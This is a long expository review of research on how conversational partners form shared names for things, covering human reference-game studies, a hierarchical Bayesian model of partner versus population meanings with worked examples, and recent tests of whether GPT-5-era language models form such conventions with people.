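Kronmüller and Guerra (2020) combine the two explanations in *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents*. They gave listeners descriptions that were completely ambiguous unless the listener considered who was speaking or which names were already in use, and found that the speaker's identity affected interpretation at two separate moments. They attribute the earlier effect to automatic recall triggered by cues such as the voice, and the later one to reasoning about the speaker's point of view. If they are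 right, "partner-specific" covers two abilities that usually lead to the same interpretation but lead to different ones in cases like quotation.

### How speakers adjust to a listener

The argument about speakers is similar. In *When Do Speakers Take into Account Common Ground?* (1996), Horton and Keysar had people describe a shape on a screen to a listener. The speaker could also see a second shape, and sometimes believed that the listener could see it too. Calling a circle "small" helps only if the listener can see the bigger circle next to it. Speakers who could take their time used such comparisons more when they thought the listener could see both shapes. Speakers who had to start quickly used them about equally often either way. Horton and Keysar inferred that people plan what to say from their own point of view and correct it for the listener if they have time.

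The experiment shows that people find it hard to set aside something they are looking at. It is weaker evidence about conventions, because speaker and listener had no history with the second shape, and the speaker had to keep in mind an arbitrary fact about who could see what. Other research suggests that speakers don't readily keep such facts up to date. In *How speakers adapt object descriptions to listeners under load* (Vogels, Howcroft and colleagues, 2020), people described objects to someone in a driving simulator and didn't change their descriptions when the driving became more difficult. Vogels and colleagues suggest that people may consider a listener's needs only if the cues are strong enough.

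Horton and Richard Gerrig later proposed that a partner is often such a cue. Suppose Alex often talks about birds with Oliver and never with Ned. Seeing Oliver will bring their bird conversations to mind, including any odd names they have for particular birds, and seeing Ned won't. But if she talks about films with both of them, seeing either one won't help her remember who heard which story. On this view, audience design needs no special faculty and works when ordinary memory happens to retrieve the right information in time.

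*The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production* (Horton and Gerrig, 2005) tested this with 24 groups of one director and two matchers. The director spent four rounds with each matcher, describing pictures of animals. In half the groups, the two matchers had different kinds of animal, such as birds and dogs for one and fish and frogs for the other. In the other groups, both matchers had some of every kind. The director then described all 16 animals to each matcher, who had seen only half of them before. A director could say "the firecracker bird" to a matcher who knew that name, but needed a fuller description, such as a black bird with white spots looking down to the right, for one who didn't.

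Directors adapted their descriptions to the matcher more clearly when each matcher had her own kinds of animal than when each kind was split between matchers. In both arrangements, they had talked the same amount and had all the information they needed. But it is easier to remember that someone has the birds than that she has the big shaggy dog but not the smaller one with a collar. A speaker who fails to adapt therefore isn't necessarily ignoring the listener, and may just have lost track of who has what.

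Results with older people suggest the same thing. According to the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Common Ground*, Horton and Spieler found that older speakers gave long, idiosyncratic descriptions to both familiar and unfamiliar partners, as though everything were new to both. Age affects more than memory, so this is supporting evidence at best.

Clark and Marshall suggested in 1978 that people keep a "reference diary", a mental log of events that records who was present, and search it before they decide how to refer to something. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, doubt that anyone could keep one. If Beth tells four colleagues that she is leaving her job, each of them would have to check that all the others had heard and understood, and record the result. More likely, one colleague remembers that Alan looked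 shocked and David laughed, but may later have no idea whether Claire knows, because she was there but did nothing memorable. Horton and Gerrig allow for exceptions such as secrets, where it matters who knows. They also found people in recorded phone calls who stopped to work out what the other person knew, as in "I'm trying to think if you had ever met this guy".

They also distinguish two mistakes that an agent could make too. A speaker can be wrong about what the listener knows, and get the reply "Who is Jessica?" Or he can be right that she knows Jessica but not consider that she knows two Jessicas, and get "Which Jessica?" An agent makes the first mistake if it mentions "the short deck" to Ben, who doesn't know the phrase. It makes the second if it uses the phrase with Ana after she has started another short deck, and a record of who knows the phrase wouldn't prevent this second mistake.

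Galati and Brennan propose that speakers often need only a single yes-or-no fact about a partner, such as whether they have discussed a topic with her before, rather than a detailed record of past conversations. Horton and Brennan illustrate how such a fact becomes easy to use once it is established. Korean speakers had to tell an English-speaking partner to pick the card marked "bib" when another was marked "bip", a distinction Korean doesn't make at the end of a word. They took longer to begin speaking the first time, but after that they were as quick with such pairs as with any other word.

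### Names that travel to new partners

Conventions do leave the pair that made them. In *Conversation and Convention* (2004), Malt and Sloman had an assistant play the first director and introduce one of two reasonable names for each of a set of common objects. The participants then took over as directors in turn. The assistant's choice affected which names people used and which they later said they preferred, even among participants who had never heard the assistant. A name that began as one person's choice had become, for a small group, simply what the thing was called. (How it might go on to become the name for a whole community is a question for the formal models in the next section.)

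Malt and Sloman's result is compatible with Brennan and Clark's. Malt and Sloman's objects each had two good names, so carrying one over to a new partner required no extra effort from the listener. In Brennan and Clark's study, "the loafer" was also a good name, but set C allowed a simpler one. People seem to keep using a term with a new partner when they expect that partner to understand it, and otherwise explain or drop it.

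Partners also learn things from each other that aren't about any particular object. Bangerter, Mayor and Knutsen (2020), in *Lexical entrainment without conceptual pacts*, compared ordinary pairs with pairs who got new cards every round and so had no chance to agree on names for them. The vocabulary of the pairs with new cards still narrowed, though less than that of the ordinary pairs, and the number of words they needed didn't fall consistently. They may have learned which features of the cards were worth mentioning, for instance that it helps to look for people in them instead of triangles.

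The pairs with new cards then did better than the ordinary pairs when given unfamiliar cards or a new partner. Practice with one fixed set of labels had apparently made the ordinary pairs efficient but a little inflexible. This suggests that some of what Ana's agent learns from months of work with her, such as that she settles the length of a presentation before its contents, may be useful with Ben, but that the labels themselves are not.

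### Remembering the label but not the partner

People seem able to form conventions without a conscious record of who agreed to what. Duff, Hengst and colleagues tested this in *Development of Shared Information in Communication Despite Hippocampal Amnesia* (2006). Their four main participants had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories of facts and events. Each directed a tangram game with a familiar partner, such as a relative or friend. They developed short labels for the figures and shortened their descriptions about as quickly as healthy participants did.

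The partners had normal memories and could have helped by accepting the right labels promptly. Still, the people with amnesia had to come up with a label each time they described a figure, so they must have retained something. Nobody swapped partners, so it is unclear whether what they retained was tied to the partner or just to the figure.

*The Use of Definite References Signals Declarative Memory* (2011), a follow-up by Duff, Gupta and colleagues, examined whether directors said "the" or "a". Saying "the ice skater" presumes that the listener already knows which figure is meant. Healthy directors nearly always switched to "the" once a label was in use. Directors with amnesia did so less consistently, even when they had learned the label. This suggests that a person can have the right word without being sure that the other person shares it. Ana's agent would be in the same position if it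 had a note that gave the meaning of "the short deck" but not where it came from.

Healthy people are often unsure about this too. In *Destination Memory* (2009), Gopie and MacLeod had some students tell facts to pictures of famous faces and others receive facts from the faces. Students were worse at remembering whom they had told something than at remembering who had told them. They did even worse when the facts were about themselves, and better when they first had to say the famous person's name. Gopie and MacLeod argue that talking takes up attention that would otherwise go to the listener. People probably do better in real conversations, where the listener responds, but they still sometimes tell a friend the same story twice.

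So people don't need an explicit partner record to form a convention, and they don't reliably keep one. They can manage without one because their partner is usually in front of them. Her face and voice help the speaker recall the right label, and if he gets it wrong, she asks what he means and they lose a few seconds. An agent that works from written notes has far fewer cues. If Ana and Ben both ask for a "short deck" and the model receives the same note with each request, it can't tell from the phrase alone that the note applies only to Ana. The agent may also finish Ben's slides before he can object.

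Keeping the record is far easier for software than for a person. For an agent, the diary that Horton and Gerrig thought too laborious for a human mind is only a name and a date beside each note, and writing them down doesn't distract it from the conversation. But the record can't show whether someone understood. If Ana explains "the short deck" in a group chat that includes Ben, the log will show only that he was there, as Claire was when Beth announced that she was leaving. The agent would still do well to say a little more the first time it uses the phrase with Ben, as Brennan and Clark's directors sometimes did when they used old terms with a new matcher.

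## How can a learner separate one partner's meanings from everyone's?

Some private names spread beyond the pair that made them, but most don't. An agent that has learned what Ana means by "the short deck" therefore has to decide how strongly to expect Ben to mean the same thing. If it assumes he does, it may leave out revenue figures that he wanted. But if it ignores what it has learned from other people, it has to ask every new colleague what the phrase means, even if the whole office has used it for months.

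In *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020), Robert Hawkins and three colleagues propose a hierarchical Bayesian model of how people separate one partner's meanings from everyone's. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possibility (the prior) and raises or lowers it according to how well that possibility predicts what the learner observes. The model is hierarchical because the learner updates probabilities for both the partner and the population the partner comes from at the same time.

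### Two levels of expectation

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues set out a fuller version of the model in 2021. They write $\phi_k$ for the meanings that partner $k$ gives to words, $\Theta$ for what people in general mean by them, and $D_k$ for what the learner has observed of partner $k$. After some conversation with that partner, the learner's beliefs are

$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \;\propto\; P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\; P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\; P(\Theta)$$

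On the right, $P(\Theta)$ is what the learner already believed about the population. $P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)$ is how likely it is that someone from such a population would have these particular meanings, and $P(D_k \mid \phi_k)$ is how well those meanings predict what this partner said and did. With a stranger, the learner has no $D_k$ yet and relies on its beliefs about the population. As evidence about the partner builds up, it outweighs what the learner expects of people in general. The same evidence changes the learner's estimate of $\Theta$ only a little, because one person's odd usage is easier to explain as a quirk of that person than as a fact about everyone.

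The model also explains why people describe things at length to a new partner. Suppose a speaker has two words that might suit one of two figures, and thinks a stranger has a 55% chance of taking each word to mean the right one. Using both words instead of one lowers the chance of misleading the stranger from 45% to about 20%, because both words would have to point to the wrong figure. Both point to the right figure about 30% of the time, and otherwise they conflict and leave the stranger no worse off than before. The longer description is worth the effort until the listener has chosen correctly a few times, after which one word is nearly as safe.

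A learner can also find out how much people differ. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain this with bags of marbles. If you have emptied 20 bags and each was either all black or all white, you can infer from one black marble in a new bag that the rest are probably black. If the 20 bags were all mixed, you can infer little from one black marble. A learner with a fixed prior learns nothing about bags in general, so the first 20 bags don't help it with the next one.

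### Three ways to treat Ben

A learner must decide how strongly data about one person should inform estimates about another, which statisticians call pooling. Complete pooling treats everyone as the same, while no pooling treats each person as unrelated to the rest. Partial pooling, which the hierarchical model uses, lets people differ but assumes they come from a common population.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Let $\theta$ be the chance that someone who says "the short deck" means five slides without financial figures. Before the agent has heard anyone use the phrase, it describes its uncertainty about $\theta$ with a Beta(1,4) distribution. The average of a Beta($a$,$b$) distribution is $a/(a+b)$, here $1/5 = 0.20$. Each use with the special meaning adds one to $a$, and each use with the ordinary meaning adds one to $b$. If Ana then uses the phrase eight times, always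 in her special sense, her figure becomes

$$\frac{1+8}{1+4+8} = \frac{9}{13} \approx 0.69$$

With full pooling, Ben's figure is also 0.69, although he has never used the phrase. If he then uses it eight times in the ordinary sense, the shared figure falls to $9/21$, or 0.43, so Ben's usage makes the agent less sure that Ana means the phrase in her own sense. With no pooling, Ben's usage doesn't affect Ana's figure, which stays at 0.69, but Ben starts at 0.20 no matter how many of his colleagues use the phrase as Ana does.

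For partial pooling, the agent also needs to be unsure about the population average. Suppose it gives that average a Beta(20,80) distribution, which again centres on 0.20, and expects individuals to vary around it about as much as Beta(1,4) allows. The three learners then compare as follows:

| Learner | Ana after 8 uses | Ben, after Ana's 8 uses | Ben, if Ana and nine others each use it 8 times in her sense |
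|---|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| No pooling | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Partial pooling | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

(Ana's own figure is slightly higher with partial pooling because her eight uses also raise the population average.)

How far the agent's estimate for Ben moves depends on how sure the agent was about the population. With a vaguer Beta(2,8) in place of Beta(20,80), Ana's eight uses alone would raise Ben's estimate to 0.41. So even with partial pooling, an agent that knows little about the office can infer too much about Ben from one talkative user.

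What the agent learns about variation among colleagues also affects how quickly it adapts to Ben once he speaks. If it starts from Beta(1,4), one use in the special sense would raise its estimate for Ben from 0.20 to 0.33. If it had found that each colleague nearly always sticks to one meaning, it might start from Beta(0.2,0.8), which has the same average, and the same use would raise the estimate to 0.60.

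Partial pooling isn't always more accurate than full pooling. A worked example from Stan, a software project for Bayesian statistics, estimates the batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 turns at bat in 1970. Roberto Clemente got a hit in 40% of his, so his estimate was 0.40 with no pooling, compared with 0.27 with full pooling and 0.32 with partial pooling. He averaged 0.35 over the rest of the season, so partial pooling came closest. But across all 18 players, the estimates were off by an average of about 0.03 with either full or partial pooling, and about 0.06 with no pooling. Full pooling did well because the players were fairly similar. It would do much worse with a phrase that means one thing to Ana and another to nearly everybody else.

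Agents that model users have often kept each user's memory separate, which amounts to no pooling. *From Atom to Community* (2026) criticises this and proposes linking similar memories across users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) comes closer to the hierarchical model. Its chatbot tutor learns from earlier students what range of preferences to expect, then works out over 24 questions which of six teaching styles suits the current student. This removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable loss from picking styles at random. However, that comparison doesn't separate what the tutor learned from earlier students from what it learned from the current one, and a language model played all the students. The study is also only indirect evidence about conventions, because a new student can prefer a style of answer without any history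 with the tutor.

### The experiment with networks of four

Hawkins and his colleagues tested the three kinds of pooling on 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a repeated reference game with the other three in turn, playing 16 trials with each partner and using the same four tangrams throughout. Partners swapped roles after every four trials, and players could see from coloured avatars who they were talking to.

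Within a pair, descriptions became about 17% shorter with each block. When players changed partners, their descriptions became about 54% longer, which full pooling can't explain. But the opening descriptions also became about 18% shorter with each new partner, and under no pooling they should have stayed the same length. (These percentages convert regression coefficients of −0.19, 0.43 and −0.20 on the logarithm of the word count, on the assumption that the logarithms are natural ones.)

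Players could also have opened with shorter descriptions because they had become better at describing tangrams. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues acknowledge that a no-pooling learner who also improved with practice would show all three changes in length. Their best evidence against this explanation is the words people chose. Pairs in the same group often began with different labels, but as players switched partners, even those not currently paired came to use more of the same words. Practice could shorten everyone's descriptions, but it wouldn't lead each group to settle on its own labels.

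Full pooling would also produce a shared vocabulary, but in simulations it made agreement within pairs fall from 99% to 85% after the first change of partner, because agents kept using words from their previous game. People showed no detectable drop, though a study of 23 groups could miss a small one. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues also ran the simulations with many different settings, and only partial pooling regularly made descriptions lengthen when partners changed but start shorter with each new partner than with the one before. They compared these general patterns without fitting the models to what each person wrote, so the experiment supports the idea of two levels more than it supports any particular settings for the models.

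It also shows how a private label can become a community convention. Each new partner who accepts the label makes it a safer guess with the next partner. For the label to become a convention, people must also keep needing it. English speakers share words such as "maple" and "fir", but usually have no common names for the individual trees in their gardens, because they seldom need to tell other people about a particular tree.

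### Evidence that fades

The calculation for Ana treats a use from last year like one from this morning. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues let older observations count for less, partly because people forget and partly because a partner's usage may drift. (As printed, their formula multiplies the probability of each observation by its weight, which would cancel out when the learner compares possible meanings. The weight presumably belongs in the exponent.)

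Suppose the evidence from Ana's eight uses loses 10% of its remaining weight each month. After a year in which she doesn't use the phrase, it counts for $8 \times 0.9^{12} \approx 2.26$ uses, and her figure is

$$\frac{1+2.26}{1+4+2.26} \approx 0.45$$

Ana's figure has fallen from 0.69 to 0.45, about halfway to 0.20, the value for someone the agent knows nothing about. The agent has no evidence that Ana has changed her mind, but it is less sure that she hasn't. Whether 0.45 is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The figure also depends on whether evidence fades with time or with each trial. In the simulations it faded with each trial, so a year of silence would not have changed Ana's figure.

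An agent can only do this arithmetic if it records how often and when each preference came up. According to *HabitusMem* (2026), agent memories typically store a preference picked up from a passing remark in the same form as one the user has confirmed many times. The note "Short deck: 5 slides, no financials" would look the same after one use as after eight, and without a date, the agent couldn't tell how much to discount it for age.

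### Where the model is weak

All these figures assume that the agent finds out what Ana meant each time, as players in the reference game did. If it instead counts each set of slides she doesn't complain about as a confirmed use, it could reach 0.69 largely from its own guesses.

Somebody must also decide which users the model treats as one population. According to *Agentic-Priors* (2026), the general condition for learning about a new user from earlier ones is that the earlier users should come from the same population of preferences and have done a comparable task. Ana's usage is better evidence about Ben if he works in her sales team than if he works in the legal department.

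In *Respect the code*, Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021) added a group level to the model, between the partner and the population. They put 132 people into teams of four, labelled red or blue, and had them play with their teammates. The players then described the same tangrams for a future member of their own team and for one of the other team. They used 8.0 words on average for their own team and 8.9 for the other, compared with 9.4 for their very first partner. Players treated their descriptions as partly specific to the team, but the difference was less than a word. The model had predicted shorter descriptions for new teammates. Arbitrary colours may have given players too little reason to expect shared words. Real groups can have a much clearer effect. The paper describes a 1987 study by Isaacs and Clark in which people talking about New York landmarks could tell within a handful of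 utterances whether their partner knew the city, and adjusted their descriptions. But the team model took each person's group as given and allowed only one, whereas Ben might be in the sales team, new to the company and on a project with the lawyers.

Sudden change is harder for the model than slow drift. If Ana starts using "the short deck" in its ordinary sense tomorrow, her eight earlier uses still count almost in full, and it takes six uses in the new sense to bring her figure below one half. Yet in Ibarra and Tanenhaus's toy-building experiment, "the wrench" could suddenly become "the leg". Faster fading would help the model adapt, but the model would also learn less from consistent use. With the setting from the simulations, in which evidence keeps 80% of its weight from one trial to the next, a single contrary use would bring Ana's figure below one half, but eight consistent uses would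 have brought it to only 0.56. A better learner would allow for the possibility that a partner has switched, instead of discounting all old evidence at the same rate.

Finally, the learner can choose only among meanings that somebody has listed in advance. The Ana example has two meanings, and the agents in the simulations of changing partners had two objects and four words. Ana could use the phrase for something that isn't listed, such as a two-page summary for the board. As the list of possible words and meanings grows, the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues suggest approximating it with neural networks.

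People seem to apply some of what they learn from one convention to similar things, rather than learning each convention separately. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), 151 pairs described 20 tangrams separately, played a reference game with ten other tangrams, and then described the original 20 again. Partners' descriptions of figures they had never discussed became slightly more alike, by 0.03 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The more a figure looked like those in the game, the more closely players' descriptions of it followed the wording they had used there. The evidence that this depended on having named a similar figure repeatedly, rather than just once, was less clear. If Ana asks for "the short report" for the first time, a colleague who knows that her "short deck" leaves out the financial figures might wonder whether the report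 should too, which a learner that stores each phrase separately would have no reason to do.

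## Do current language models form conventions with people?

Whether Ana and her agent develop shared terms depends partly on how she treats a machine partner. People often adopt a computer's words, even when it has responded correctly to their own. In two experiments that Brennan described in 1996, users put questions to a database system whose replies secretly came from a person. If a user typed "what college does Aida attend?", the system might reply that the school Aida attends is Williams. Users then adopted the system's word 37% of the time, or 94% of the time if the system had first asked whether they meant "school". When users spoke, the figures were 58% and 88%. They often still used the system's word after asking about several other things, so they weren't just echoing the last word they had heard.

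People are more likely to adopt a partner's word for something when they believe the partner is a computer. In *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) describe a game in which participants took turns naming pictures with an unseen partner. The partner was always a computer program, but some participants thought it was a person. Participants named a picture twice, for instance as a bench, and saw both times that the partner had picked the right one. Then the partner called it a seat. Participants switched to this less natural name 67% of the time if they believed the partner was a computer, and 15% of the time if they believed it was a person.

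The difference seems to come from what people think a computer can understand. In another experiment, some participants saw a start-up screen for a "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date, and others saw one for a "Professional edition". The program behaved identically in both cases, but people adopted more names from the basic version. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports both effects across five experiments, with speech as well as typing. People were also slow to revise their low opinion of a computer. They kept making extra allowances for it after seeing that it understood their own word, whereas they stopped making them for a partner they took for a non-native speaker once they saw that he understood it.

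So if Ana starts saying "the summary deck" because the agent does, she may only be avoiding a phrase she doesn't trust it to understand. Her use of the term wouldn't show that they agree on what goes into the slides.

People also adapt to today's chatbots, which are far more fluent than those earlier computers. In *Who Accommodates Whom*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 conversations between real users and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's style resembled the user's from the start, and users gradually came to use pronouns more like the model did. This is only indirect evidence about conventions, because the study measured function words such as pronouns and articles, not names for things.

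### Early tests of language models

In *Talk less, interact better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) used sets of four photographs and simulated human partners to test whether models adapt in turn. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, models could often follow increasingly short descriptions as matchers, but had more trouble shortening their own as directors. The instruction that helped most was to write ever shorter messages, reusing the same words.

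Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, tested three vision language models (VLMs), which accept images as well as text. Two copies of the same model played a photo-matching game with each other. GPT-4.1 did best of the three, with 15.0 points out of 18, but it used 800 words per game. People scored 16.6 and used 338 words. Some of GPT-4.1's points came from copying its partner's answers in games where the same answers happened to be right for both, so a good score was poor evidence that the two copies had understood each other. Neither experiment paired a model with a live person.

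### GPT-5 and ten tangrams

Jones and colleagues paired people with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, which limits how much the model works through a problem before it replies. In their first experiment, 109 participants each described and identified tangrams with one partner for 50 turns. The same ten figures came up once in every block of ten turns. Some participants had a human partner and others had GPT-5, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The researchers also paired copies of GPT-5 with each other.

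| Pair | Accuracy, start to end | Words per message, start to end | Word overlap with the previous block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure at the end |

Mixed pairs' accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points, compared with 12 for human pairs, who had less room to improve. But mixed pairs still finished below the level at which human pairs had started. Pairs of models began with accuracy almost as low as that of mixed pairs, then rose to 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth.

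People and GPT-5 described the figures differently. Between people, 68% of messages compared a figure to something, such as an ice skater, and 12% described its geometry. Between copies of GPT-5, only 5% of messages used comparison alone, and the rest described shapes or did both. These shares are approximate because a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the messages. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which gave it fewer short labels to pick up. Of the people who played with GPT-5, 83% thought their partner was an AI.

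Changing GPT-5's style made it seem more human, but it still didn't coordinate with people as well as they did with each other. In a second experiment with 142 people, Jones and colleagues gave some copies of the model a "humanlike" prompt, with instructions to use comparisons, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. One description shrank from "leaping dancer" followed by a list of triangles to just "leaping dancer". GPT-5's partners took it for a human 59% of the time, up from 12% with the original prompt, and messages in these games were about as short as those between people. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed far below that of human pairs. Word overlap didn't reliably improve and also stayed lower than between people.

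The prompt may have caused some of the remaining misunderstandings. It instructed GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions as the game went on, whether or not its partner had understood them, so GPT-5 may have dropped details that its partner still needed. Human directors shorten a description more when the matcher has just got it right. The researchers had also refined the prompt by watching copies of GPT-5 play each other, so it may have suited a GPT-5 matcher better than a human one. Pairs of models using this prompt were accurate, consistent and brief.

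### GPT-5.2 as director and as matcher

Jones and colleagues' players swapped roles every turn, so their overall figures don't show whether mixed pairs struggled more when the model was describing or when it was choosing. Zeng and colleagues kept the roles fixed for all four rounds and studied 89 pairs: 32 of two people, 22 with a human director and GPT-5.2 as matcher, 17 with GPT-5.2 as director and a human matcher, and 18 of two copies of GPT-5.2. Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90%.

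When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. After the first round, the model sometimes described the baskets out of order or described the wrong one. One matcher spent two rounds working out which of two similar bucket-shaped baskets GPT-5.2 meant. In the third round, the model instead described a basket shaped like a cat's head, so the matcher could not get it right.

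In such cases the model had lost its place, which is a different problem from failing to agree on a name. The model's descriptions also shared fewer and fewer words with those from the round before, which Zeng and colleagues interpret as a lack of entrainment. Part of that drop may also come from the model losing its place, because a description of the wrong basket will share few words with an earlier description of the right one.

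When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy was the lowest of any pairing in the first round and didn't reliably improve, although these pairs used the most words and turns. In one game, the director mentioned a front-facing rabbit basket, and the model asked whether it had little feet. The director later added that it had red eyes, then dropped that detail and settled on "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 still confirmed it as the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet. Zeng and colleagues see this as inflexible. The reply shows that the model could draw on what the pair had said before, but it repeated every detail where a human matcher would probably have typed "ok".

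People noticed the difference, rating human partners at 4.7 to 4.8 out of 5 for capability and GPT-5.2 at 2.6 to 2.8. They also rated how much the collaboration had improved. People with human partners gave ratings of 4.5 to 4.9, while those who had directed GPT-5.2 gave 2.8 and those who had followed its directions gave 2.1. Some of the people following its directions had started by asking questions and then given up.

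One line in GPT-5.2's prompt may have made it less likely to reuse old names. In every round, the prompt stated that feedback from earlier rounds "shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the same twelve baskets had only changed places. The general instructions that people received contained no such statement. However, other researchers have also found little entrainment. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) mentions an experiment in which people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, and partners' reuse of words was weak and declined over time.

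### Why pairs of models did well in one experiment and not the other

Accuracy rose from 56% to 99% when copies of GPT-5 played Jones and colleagues' game, but fell from 92% to 77% when copies of GPT-5.2 played Zeng and colleagues' game. In both games, the models wrote long descriptions that repeated much of their earlier wording. Jones and colleagues count stable wording that raises accuracy as a convention, whereas Zeng and colleagues also expect partners to need less effort. This difference in definition doesn't explain why accuracy rose in one game and fell in the other.

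A third experiment helps narrow down the reasons. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play with coloured tangram pieces.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
| Pictures | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets | 20 coloured tangram pieces |
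| Roles | Swap every turn | Fixed | Swap after each correct guess |
| Feedback | After every choice | After each round of 12 | After every guess |
| Accuracy | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% | 95% overall, lower in later rounds |
| Description length | Almost unchanged | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Feedback probably explains much of the improvement in Jones and colleagues' game. After each turn, both copies learned which figure the director had meant. From the second block on, the matcher could look for an earlier message with similar wording and choose the figure that went with it. Models are good at finding such matches in their context. This would explain the sudden jump in the second block and why the descriptions could stay long, since the matcher can most easily recognise wording that hardly changes. Zeng and colleagues' models, by contrast, were given their results only after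 placing all twelve baskets, along with the misleading statement that these were different baskets.

Swapping roles may also have helped, because each copy of GPT-5 had to describe figures its partner had already described and could reuse the partner's words. But Wang and colleagues' players also swapped roles and got feedback after every guess, and their accuracy still declined. Their accuracy was already high at the start, as was that of Zeng and colleagues' pairs, so they had little room to improve. Only Jones and colleagues gave their models a task that was hard at first.

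Using tangrams instead of baskets is a weaker explanation. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell tested pairs of five older models on tangrams in 2025 and found no convention formation comparable to that of human pairs, who improved from 78% to 96%.

Reasoning effort seems to matter more. Zeng and colleagues reran their game with GPT-5.2 at higher reasoning settings, and pairs got 92% right in the last round with low or medium reasoning and 100% with high reasoning. With a simpler prompt and still no reasoning, accuracy fell from 100% to 75%, so the elaborate instructions weren't the main problem. By the researchers' description, the simpler prompt dropped the advice on communication and the request to reason step by step, but apparently kept the line about different baskets. They played each version at most twice, and one basket changes the accuracy in a single game by 8 points.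 They see no sign of common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets right has little room to improve. More reasoning may only have kept GPT-5.2 from losing its place. The pair with high reasoning also used more words than the original pairs.

Two copies of a model may keep using the same words without having agreed on them. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. They made each artificial pair by combining messages about the same piece from a similar stage of two different games. If partners settle on their own terms, real pairs should share more words than artificial pairs. For people, the odds that a turn contained a shared term were nearly seven times as high in real pairs. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained a shared term in both real and artificial pairs.

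The GPT-5 result is less informative than it looks. GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two messages about the same piece would have shared a term, whether or not the partners had influenced each other. Conventions also had little time to form. A game ended as soon as a director revealed the code that identified a piece, so the GPT-5 copies referred to each piece only 1.7 times per game on average.

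In Jones and colleagues' game, the rise in accuracy is better evidence of a convention than the shared wording is. Two copies of GPT-5 with no shared history understood each other only 56% of the time, so the later success must have depended on what had happened in the game. Nobody moved a copy to a new game and let it keep its history, so we don't know whether the success depended on the particular partner.

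### Why people and models misunderstand each other

A model has little reason to be brief, because it doesn't get tired of typing as people do and none of these games penalised long messages. This would explain why GPT-5 kept writing 56 words when its partner would have understood a much shorter message. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to be concise, but this had little effect. Length can't be the main reason for the misunderstandings, though, because they continued when the "humanlike" prompt had made GPT-5's messages as short as a person's.

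Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models see the figures differently. If so, two people or two copies of a model would have a shared way of seeing to build on, which a person and a model would lack. GPT-5's preference for geometry fits this idea, as does a finding from *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025). That study trained a model to form conventions, but the model couldn't produce distinct descriptions of different tangrams before the researchers adapted the part of it that processes images.

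Pairs of different models also did worse than pairs of the same model. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the last round, whichever model was directing. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the partner, accuracy never exceeded 63%. These results again come from at most two games for each arrangement.

However, a shared way of seeing does not seem to be the main reason copies of GPT-5 did better together than mixed pairs, because the two groups scored about the same in the first block (56% and 54%). The copies pulled ahead only once they had feedback, so their advantage may have come from matching new messages to old ones, which is much harder for a person faced with long lists of shapes. People also understood GPT-5.2's first descriptions of baskets about as well as they understood each other's. Different ways of seeing probably make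 it harder to agree, especially on tangrams, but Knutsen and Le Bigot's human pairs usually reached agreement despite them.

A third possibility is that models don't notice which descriptions have worked. Jones and colleagues measured how closely each description followed the pair's previous one for the same figure. When GPT-5 described figures to another copy of itself, its wording stayed closer to the earlier description if that had succeeded. With a human matcher, earlier success had no detectable effect. It did have an effect in games with the "humanlike" prompt, but accuracy there was still poor, so failing to notice success can't be the whole explanation either. The measure is also indirect, because an easy figure will tend to get both correct answers and steady descriptions, even from a director who ignores the answers.

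### What newer models might change

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models will probably lose their place less often, since GPT-5.2 seemed to improve at this when it had more time to reason. They won't necessarily be briefer, because GPT-5 was wordy even at high reasoning effort.

It is harder to predict how models would do with people if they used more reasoning. Jones and colleagues used low reasoning in games with human partners, and Zeng and colleagues used none, to keep the conversation moving. They tried higher settings only between copies of the model. Some of the gap between human pairs and human-AI pairs may therefore come from the limited reasoning, and testing the same models with more reasoning could show how much.

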